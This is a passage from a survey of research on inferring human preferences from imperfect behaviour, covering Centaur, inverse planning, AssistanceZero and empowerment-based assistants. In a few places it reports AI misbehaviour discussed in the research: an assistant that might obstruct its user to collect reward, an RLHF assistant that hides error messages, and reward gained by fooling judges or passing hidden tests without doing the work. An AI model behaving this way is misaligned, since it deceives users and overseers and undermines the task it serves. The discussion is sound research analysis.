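Critics object that an account like this can fit almost any behaviour, because the modeller can choose a goal, a set of available procedures and penalties for time and effort that make the behaviour optimal. For example, a modeller could say that someone who eats cake on a diet finds resistance too tiring. Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource-rational analysis is a method for building models, and that each model makes predictions that can fail. In one model of anchoring, people start from the anchor and adjust until further adjustment is no longer worth the effort. The model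 implies that people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder and colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments in 2018. This answers the objection where an experimenter can set the penalties independently. An assistant watching someone at home usually can't do that, so it could still interpret any behaviour it saw as optimal.

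### Ten thousand gambles

Influential studies of risky choice used a few dozen problems, too few to separate many of the rival theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid people according to one of their choices, picked at random. They then trained neural networks to find the best possible version of each type of theory. The expected-utility network, for example, could learn any utility function u, but had to choose gamble A with probability proportional to

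exp(η · Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ).

This is the noisily rational rule with η in place of β.

| Type of theory | What can affect a gamble's value | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Its own outcomes and their true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The same, with learned decision weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility and two weighting functions, blended according to both gambles | 84.15% |
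| Unrestricted network | Anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

The noisily rational rule does fairly well once it has the right utility function. It predicted the majority's choice in four out of five problems, and the least restricted model added only 3.4 percentage points. The largest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was compared with, which the rule does not allow. None of 21 other published theories outperformed prospect theory.

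The results also weaken the case for fixed parameters such as a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. In the mixture model, one of the two utility functions shows loss aversion and the other treats gains and losses alike. The weight on each depends mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and on how much the outcomes vary. People overweighted small probabilities, but much less than in typical applications of prospect theory. However, the participants worked online and picked a plainly better gamble less reliably than people in earlier laboratory studies, so the networks may have learned some inattention along with the preferences.

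Theory and data also differ when people's choices depend on what another person will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted these decisions more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

### Centaur

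A model of how people gamble cannot predict how they learn or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all three with one model, Centaur. They built a dataset, Psych-101, by transcribing into text 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

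For people not included in its training data, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of specialised cognitive models. This means Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent (geometric mean) to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also predicted choices better than a specialised model when a familiar task was given a new story about magic carpets, and when a third option was added to a two-option task.

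The specialised models were at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everybody. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit such models to each person separately.

Some critics suspected that Centaur was continuing patterns in people's past choices without using the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat specialised models even when the text described no task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to answer J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, although its predictions were most accurate with the original instructions.

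In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed parts of the text. Without the instructions, 84 per cent remained. When they also replaced what participants had seen and been told with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. The models therefore could not rely on past choices alone in most experiments, although they could in some of those the earlier critics had examined. These results make the shortcut explanation much less plausible for models of this kind, but Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself.

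They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on experiments like those in training. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and the improvement with size showed no sign of levelling off. Choices in kitchens and offices are even less like those in Psych-101 than the choices in these experiments, so good scores on the dataset are little evidence of how well such a model would serve a household assistant.

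Another objection is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova and colleagues use a task in which one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap halfway through. People rarely switch options, so a model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, but if it plays by itself, it keeps choosing the losing option after the swap. Centaur responded only weakly to the swap when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that on the same task Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could earn as much as people while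 choosing differently, but the two reports on exploration are harder to reconcile.

Researchers who instead use an ordinary chatbot to simulate a person have reason to be cautious. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 about three and a half times its size, and finds that the training after a language model's initial training on text consistently makes its choices less like people's. It also finds that the gap is growing in newer models.

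An assistant has to predict the behaviour of one particular user, but neither dataset follows the same person from one experiment to another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a person will do in one experiment from her behaviour in a different one. In one comparison on test data, the model's average negative log-likelihood was 0.110 lower than Centaur's.

### Why prediction does not settle what people want

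*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The journal *Science* (2025) reported similar doubts from other cognitive scientists, who noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed. Oh and Gobet accept that models like theirs explain nothing about how people choose. They propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

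Even perfect predictions would not remove the difficulty for preference learning. A perfect predictor would supply the person's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a machine that knows this policy cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

The person who turned down the coin toss may have refused because losing 100 really would hurt her more than twice as much as winning 100 would please her. In that case the loss-aversion parameter λ belongs in her reward function, and a machine acting for her should refuse too. Or she may exaggerate how bad the loss would feel, in which case λ belongs in the behavioural model and the machine should accept. Prospect theory predicts her refusal in both cases, so it can't be used to decide between them. Similarly, a machine could not work out whether to bring the fruit or the chocolate bar in Amsterdam just from a model that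 correctly predicted both choices.

Researchers can get further evidence by asking people to judge their own choices. In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then showed them where their choices between lotteries had broken those rules. Many then revised their choices to follow the rules. A designer could have a machine give more weight to the revised choices than to the original ones, but that would be a normative assumption. A person who saw the conflict and kept her original choice might disagree with the rule.

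## Experiments on inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

People work out what others want every day, and often agree about it, even though behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer. Psychologists have studied what people assume when they make these inferences, and computer scientists have tested whether machines can succeed with similar assumptions. Most of these experiments use simulated people. The main reason, given in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), is that an experimenter doesn't know a real person's true reward function and so can't check whether a machine has inferred it correctly.

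### People as inverse planners

Someone who sees a woman suddenly stop, turn and run the other way may think that she has changed her mind, or that she has finished one errand and is rushing to the next. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people reach such explanations by *inverse planning*. They use a rough idea of how someone with a given goal would move to reason backwards from the movement to the goal. The calculation is the same as in IRL with a noisily rational person, but here it is a theory of how people think.

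To test the theory, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, and that the aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not the walls. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the predictions of four model observers with different assumptions about goals.

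| What the observer assumes | Correlation with ratings during the movement | Correlation with ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the latest step matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last observer does no real inverse planning. It takes the alien's goal to be whatever the alien has just moved towards, and it does almost as well as the best observer because most paths point clearly to a single goal. The difference shows when an alien walks around a wall that has a gap in it. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. People took this into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The simple rule gave both goals about the same rating.

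An observer model that allows only one fixed goal has to treat every change of direction as a mistake. It matched people's ratings best with the rationality parameter β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model that allowed goals to change. A machine that considers too few goals can therefore underestimate how rational someone is, like the robot that mistook its owner's low-calorie orders for errors.

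The judgements came from real people, but the dots had no goals, so no rating could be right or wrong. The participants also knew from the cover story that each alien was pursuing one of three goals. The experiments therefore support inverse planning as an account of how people choose among goals they are already considering, but don't show how people come up with those goals. The assumption that others act efficiently seems to appear early in life. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had found that infants between six and twelve months old expect even simple moving shapes to take the most efficient path to a goal.

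*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the model to an observer who infers from a person's movements what that person wants, believes and can see.

### A person who walks past a doughnut shop

Real people also make systematic mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a machine that allows for two kinds, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A *naive* discounter does not foresee that she will change her mind, while a *sophisticated* one does. The machine models many possible people, each with her own preferences, beliefs, level of noise and strength of discounting. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule.

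Their example is a walk to lunch, with numbers invented here to illustrate the inference. Alice and Beth both value a meal at a vegetarian café at 22 and a doughnut at 10. Something d steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + d). The direct route to the café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the same shop is slightly nearer, in a different direction.

| Option | Steps away | Value at the start |
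|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.67 |
| Doughnut shop on the direct route | 6 | 1.43 |
| Café by the direct route | 9 | 2.20 |
| Café by a detour | 11 | 1.83 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the direct route. One step from the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 to her, and the café, now four steps away, is worth 22/5 = 4.4. She goes in and has a doughnut. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same. For her, the direct route leads to a doughnut worth 1.43, so she takes the detour.

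Random errors alone cannot explain Alice's path well, because she should have kept walking if she prefers the café and gone to the nearer shop if she prefers doughnuts. A machine that allows for naive discounting can explain both halves of the walk and also infer how much she likes the café. Given the value of a doughnut and the strength of her discounting, the machine could place the café's value to her above 16.7, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer shop, and below 25, because otherwise she would have resisted the doughnuts. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 20 and 25, because if the café were worth more than 25 to her, she could have trusted herself on the direct route.

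In practice the machine knows none of these numbers, so it ends up with a range of possible combinations. Allowing for false beliefs adds more possibilities. Alice may not have known that the nearer shop was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues compared the machine's explanations with those of real people in three experiments:

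- They told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and showed them two earlier trips to the café. Out of four explanations, these people gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation for Beth's.
- They gave other people no such background and asked for explanations in their own words, 31 people for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences now scored higher than temptation, and the machine had the same three explanations at the top as the people did. It rated temptation lower because temptation fits only if the preferences fall within a narrow range.
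- They showed 50 people three trips by one person, who had doughnuts twice and once took the detour to the café. The machine gave a probability of 59 per cent that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed.

The last result has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Even so, a machine that only counted choices, or treated the detour as noise, would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

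Alice and Beth were fictional, so the raters' judgements show that the machine's explanations seem sensible to people, not that they are correct. If people are too ready to assume that others secretly want the healthy option, the explanations of a machine with the same bias will match their judgements. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning how a person plans

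Evans and colleagues had to program both kinds of mistake by hand, and nobody has a complete list of the mistakes people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong mistake with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributed every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

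They therefore tried to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved this impossible without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- *Known rewards.* The machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to predict her behaviour from the map and the rewards. On maps with unknown rewards, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess at the rewards until the predicted behaviour matches hers.
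- *Near-optimal planning.* The machine first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner. It then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated people. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias: a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who was overconfident that their moves would succeed, and one who was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

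| How the machine modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained on a perfect planner | 67.0 |
| Network trained on a noisily rational planner | 79.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 |
| Network and rewards learned together, with neither further assumption | 2.6 |

Learning the behavioural model scored seven to ten points higher than assuming noisy rationality. But a neural network plans imperfectly. When the person planned perfectly, the two learning methods scored 86.9 and 88.5, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning was much larger than the gain from learning the behavioural model.

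The detailed results support this only for people who make no random errors. For all five noise-free biases, the exact algorithm did better than either learning method, even though it wrongly assumed perfect planning.

The exact algorithm scored below 10 for two of the twelve simulated people, the noisy versions of the perfect planner and the overconfident one, and averaged only 71.9 over all twelve. Laboratory studies show that real people choose noisily, so the learning methods may be more useful than their inventors concluded. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact algorithm designed for people who choose noisily, which would have been a fairer comparison.

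The bottom row of the table illustrates the impossibility theorem. With neither further assumption, the machine predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the machine that started near-optimal, but it learned almost nothing about what the planner wanted.

Even the high scores make the machines seem to have learned more than they did. On these grids, a machine can do well by finding the best square and staying there, even if its estimates of the other squares are wrong.

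### When a bias helps and when it misleads

Chan and colleagues found that a machine can learn more about a person's goals from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, provided it knows about the bias.

A simplified version of one of their grids shows why. A reward worth 4 lies far away, and one worth 1 lies nearby. The robot knows about the distant reward but thinks the nearby one could be worth 0, 1 or 3, each with a probability of one third.

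| The person | What the robot assumes | What she does | Robot's belief in the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans far ahead | She plans far ahead | Goes to the far reward | 33% |
| Is short-sighted | She is short-sighted | Goes to the near reward | 50% |
| Is short-sighted | She is noisily rational, with β at 2 | Goes to the near reward | 2% |

The person who plans ahead goes to the far reward in all three cases, so the robot learns nothing from her. The short-sighted person can't see that far and goes to the near reward whenever it is worth anything, so her choice rules out a value of 0. But a robot that models her as noisily rational assumes that she compared both rewards. It expects her to choose the near one 12 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 and only 0.2 per cent of the time if it is worth 1. It therefore becomes 98 per cent sure that the near reward is worth 3, and does worse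 than if it had ignored her choice.

Random errors can help a robot infer goals too, as they did when the coffee robot learned from how often its owner had tea. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can learn nothing about a person's reward function from her policy if she is perfectly rational, but can identify it completely if she is noisily rational.

To see how general the effect was, they changed one part of a simulated person's planning at a time, such as how far ahead she looked or how she judged the odds. They tested these simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, at least one strength made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did. This comparison uses the best strength of each bias, so it shows that biases can help but doesn't show whether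 real people's biases do.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the machine gave the true one a probability of about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to about 50 per cent. Both figures are geometric means.

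Treating biased people as noisily rational made the machine's inferences much worse. In both the random environments and the driving simulation, its conclusions could be less accurate than its initial belief. The damage was often much smaller if the machine assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even if it mistook steep discounting for a fixed planning horizon, another form of short-sightedness, it could still do better than by assuming noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case over all reward functions, while Chan and colleagues measured averages over small sets of them.

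They consider their result good news, since it is probably easier to learn how people err than to make people rational. They also suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. No one had yet tested either idea with real people.

### Learning rewards directly from behaviour

A machine could also infer rewards without a behavioural model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using a dataset of tasks where both are known. One part of the network condenses the observed behaviour into a summary, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. They cite Hong and colleagues' 2023 result as one reason to avoid a behavioural model, because it shows that when actions are continuous, even arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to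 almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who pointed at a shelf in the training data wanted tea and the rest wanted coffee. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the network learns to value tea at 0.7 and coffee at 0.3 whenever someone points at the shelf, without needing a theory of why people point. But a single average leaves out the uncertainty that would give a robot a reason to ask which drink the person wants. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a flexible enough network trained to the lowest possible error leads to the best policy that the observed behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

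The main tests used a simulated robot arm. The machine trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the examples showed it only reaching towards the target. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means arriving at the target, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations scored 0 or less.

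The method worked better with systematic errors than with random ones, which fits the findings of Chan and colleagues. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of the target, the network can learn to reverse the mistake, whereas random movements destroy information about the target.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of the method on the grids that Shah and colleagues had used. It scored close to the maximum and at least matched the earlier method based on known rewards for all twelve kinds of simulated person. This suggests that the earlier difficulty came mainly from the imperfect neural planner, and that known rewards contain enough information for these tasks.

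The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. In a harder test, where the arm circled a point away from the target, the score on the pick-up task was 0.78 with the full dataset. It fell to 0.50 with 80 tasks, and to 0.02 when each of those tasks also had only 100 labelled states. If the labels did not cover the places a robot later visited, the network sometimes assigned those places rewards that the robot could exploit.

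Programs generated all of this behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which people performed tasks with known rewards, but the researchers used the data to fit parameters of a behavioural model, such as β. Collecting enough human behaviour to train the network would probably require assigning goals to people. People may behave differently when pursuing an assigned goal than when pursuing their own, and the theorem does not cover that difference.

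### Estimating what a person overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn the problem around. They assume that the machine knows what a driver wants, and infer what she fails to notice. Their driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. She attends to a set of objects C with probability proportional to

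exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)).

V(C) is the reward she would actually get from a plan based on the objects in C, and |C| is the number of those objects, which stands for mental effort. nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is her bias towards noticing that type.

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice would gain her 5 and that her λ for ice is −10. Attending to the ice then changes the exponent by 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so she almost always overlooks it. If noticing a parked car would gain her 50, attending to it with the same bias changes the exponent by 50 − 1 − 10 = +39, so she almost always sees the car. She would also see it without the bias, so her driving doesn't reveal whether she has one.

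In one test, a machine observed 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid. It estimated the drivers' biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars, which were the most dangerous to ignore. The biases that matter most for safety may therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

Banerjee and colleagues also looked for a case where standard IRL could not make up for lacking a model of attention. The IRL model could attribute a driver's behaviour to a liking for ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best IRL imitation mostly crossed only one and sometimes failed to reach its destination. They chose this road layout to show that such failures can happen, so the result provides little evidence of how common they are.

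A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The drivers under study were again simulated, and each attended to only one other vehicle, but the other cars followed the paths of real vehicles. The machine reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

Banerjee and colleagues name testing on human behaviour and inferring biases and rewards together as important next steps. Inferring both at once would bring back the original ambiguity, because a driver who crosses a patch of ice may have overlooked it, or may have seen it and not minded the risk.

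## Experiments with assistants that infer the user's goal

An assistant has to act while it is still inferring a person's goal, so the practical test is whether people get more done with its help. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues ran such a test in *AssistanceZero*, using an assistance game far larger than earlier ones, which had fewer than 20 possible goals.

### Building houses in Minecraft

In the experiment, a person and an assistant build a house together in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. They work on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. The two share a reward of +1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.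 The goals come from a collection of houses that people freely designed, and the tests used houses the assistant had not seen in training.

With a fixed model of the person, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard *model-free* method, which improves a policy by trial and error without predicting what will happen next. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its reward depended on the person's actions as well as its own, and on a goal it couldn't see, and the clearest early signal was that most of the blocks it placed were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions, with an extra training signal for correct blocks, helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

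| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both:

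1. From the history of the game, the network estimates which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
2. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the predictions, and works out the result.
3. It scores the result by averaging the reward over the predicted goals.
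4. It repeats this many times, concentrating on promising branches, and favours the action it has tried most often.

Training then adjusts the network's suggestions towards the actions the search preferred, and its predictions towards the true goal and the person's actual behaviour.

Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that an empty cell should hold a plank and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty. Placing a plank is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the person's next few actions will probably show whether the plank belongs there, digging the foundation first may score higher in the search. Suppose instead that the assistant has built a wall too high and the person breaks one block. If the chance that each remaining block in that row belongs there drops to 10 per cent, removing each one is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average.

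The assistant did just as well in tests when it acted on the network's output without searching, so its advantage over PPO came from better training, not from extra computation during use.

### Finding a model of the builder

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder that behaved like a person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of which were solo and half with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models with these recordings. Some models chose actions to earn reward, others copied the recorded actions, and a third kind, called piKL, searched for rewarding actions among those to which the copying model gave a high probability.

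| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copying | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates the noisily rational rule that most of the theorems use. It gave the actions people took a geometric mean probability of about one in 200,000, compared with 14 per cent for piKL. The copying model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst when paired with other simulated builders, and those trained with piKL did best. The sample was only five people, but the result agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model of human error can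 be damaging.

### Comparison with imitation

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot learn largely by predicting what programmers will type. To create an equivalent, Laidlaw and colleagues generated 10,000 sessions with a simulated builder, removed the blueprint, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. They then fine-tuned it to copy the experienced helper, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF.

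Working alone, the piKL builder took 245 actions. These two assistants saved it only four or five of them, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. AssistanceZero also built 26 per cent of the house, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the other two. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuning data came from only nine sessions with the helper, while AssistanceZero learned from many simulated games scored against the true goal. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

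In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the fine-tuned imitator, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

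After people outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out, and it finished a roof while its partner worked on another part of the house. Participants were most impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones.

### Whether assistance games remove the incentive to deceive

In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the assistant to gain nothing by fooling that person, unlike the RLHF assistant in Lang and colleagues' example, which learns to hide error messages.

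The Minecraft experiment does not test this claim. Both players see every block, so the assistant cannot hide anything, and the experiment did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF for comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues left one out because raters would have had to judge actions in isolation. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

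Their argument also relies on a reward calculated from the true goal, which a simulator can provide because the goal is set in the simulation. For language models, they suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed it. For programming, the reward could come from tests that the user can't see. The assistant would then earn no reward for fooling the user, but it could still earn reward by fooling the judge or writing code that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. The approach is further limited because, as Emmons and colleagues prove, even an assistant with exactly the right goal may do best by hiding information when the user cannot see everything.

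### Keeping the user's options open

Some researchers avoid goal inference altogether. In *AvE* (2020), the assistant instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, her ability to affect her surroundings through her own actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this by the mutual information between her action a and a later state s⁺:

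I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(s⁺ | s) − H(s⁺ | s, a)

H is entropy, so the formula measures how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the future. The assistant maximises *effective empowerment*, the discounted sum of this quantity, calculated from how she actually behaves.

Suppose a person stands in front of four doors to different rooms and picks one at random. If every door opens, her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of them, she stays where she is half the time, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that moves the boxes helps her whichever room she wants.

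Myers and colleagues prove that, when γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718 and J is the person's average reward over the goals she might have. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a lower limit on that average. The proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that every state is reachable, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is unrealistic for most people, and a guarantee about the average goal still allows the assistant to obstruct a particular person.

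The experiments tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to copy human play. The figures are average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | *AvE* | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

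Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference method did no better than random movement in two of them and much worse in the third, so this result is only weak evidence against inferring goals. No experiment has compared an empowerment method on the same task with AssistanceZero, which can infer goals well enough to be useful.

### Code that finishes the obvious part

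Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants, which often guess too far ahead and leave the programmer to fix the result. Their method, Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above 2^(−η). It trains the assistant to produce that continuation and stop. Suppose η is 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 0.80, and the next four tokens (pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. The product is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.36 after four, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

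With the language model Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, three assistants trained this way led to correct solutions for 17 to 18 per cent of 554 problems. No other training method or untrained assistant exceeded about 10 per cent. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, one assistant's advantage was smaller, at 21.8 per cent against 19.8, and within the margin of error. The results do not include a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much the assistants helped. The training programs also came from the same language model that played the programmer, which should have made the programmer's next steps unusually easy to predict.

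The 18 people in a double-blind study were harder to predict. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with two assistants in random order. One was an Empower assistant with η set to 4, which gives a much looser limit of about 0.06. The other was an untrained model capped at 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
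| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants clearly preferred Empower, but perhaps only because it interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether people solved more of the problem with Empower, so the study is better evidence of how comfortable people were with the assistant than of whether it helped them towards their goal.

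### When more options do not help

Empowerment fails when a person wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. The same problem arises with the dieter who wants someone to move the cake. If she picks cake and salad equally often, her choice carries 1 bit of information. Without the cake it carries none, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would put the cake back.

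Effective empowerment also depends on how varied her behaviour is. If she always takes the same door, her empowerment is zero however many doors are open, so the assistant gets no credit for unblocking any door, including the one she uses.

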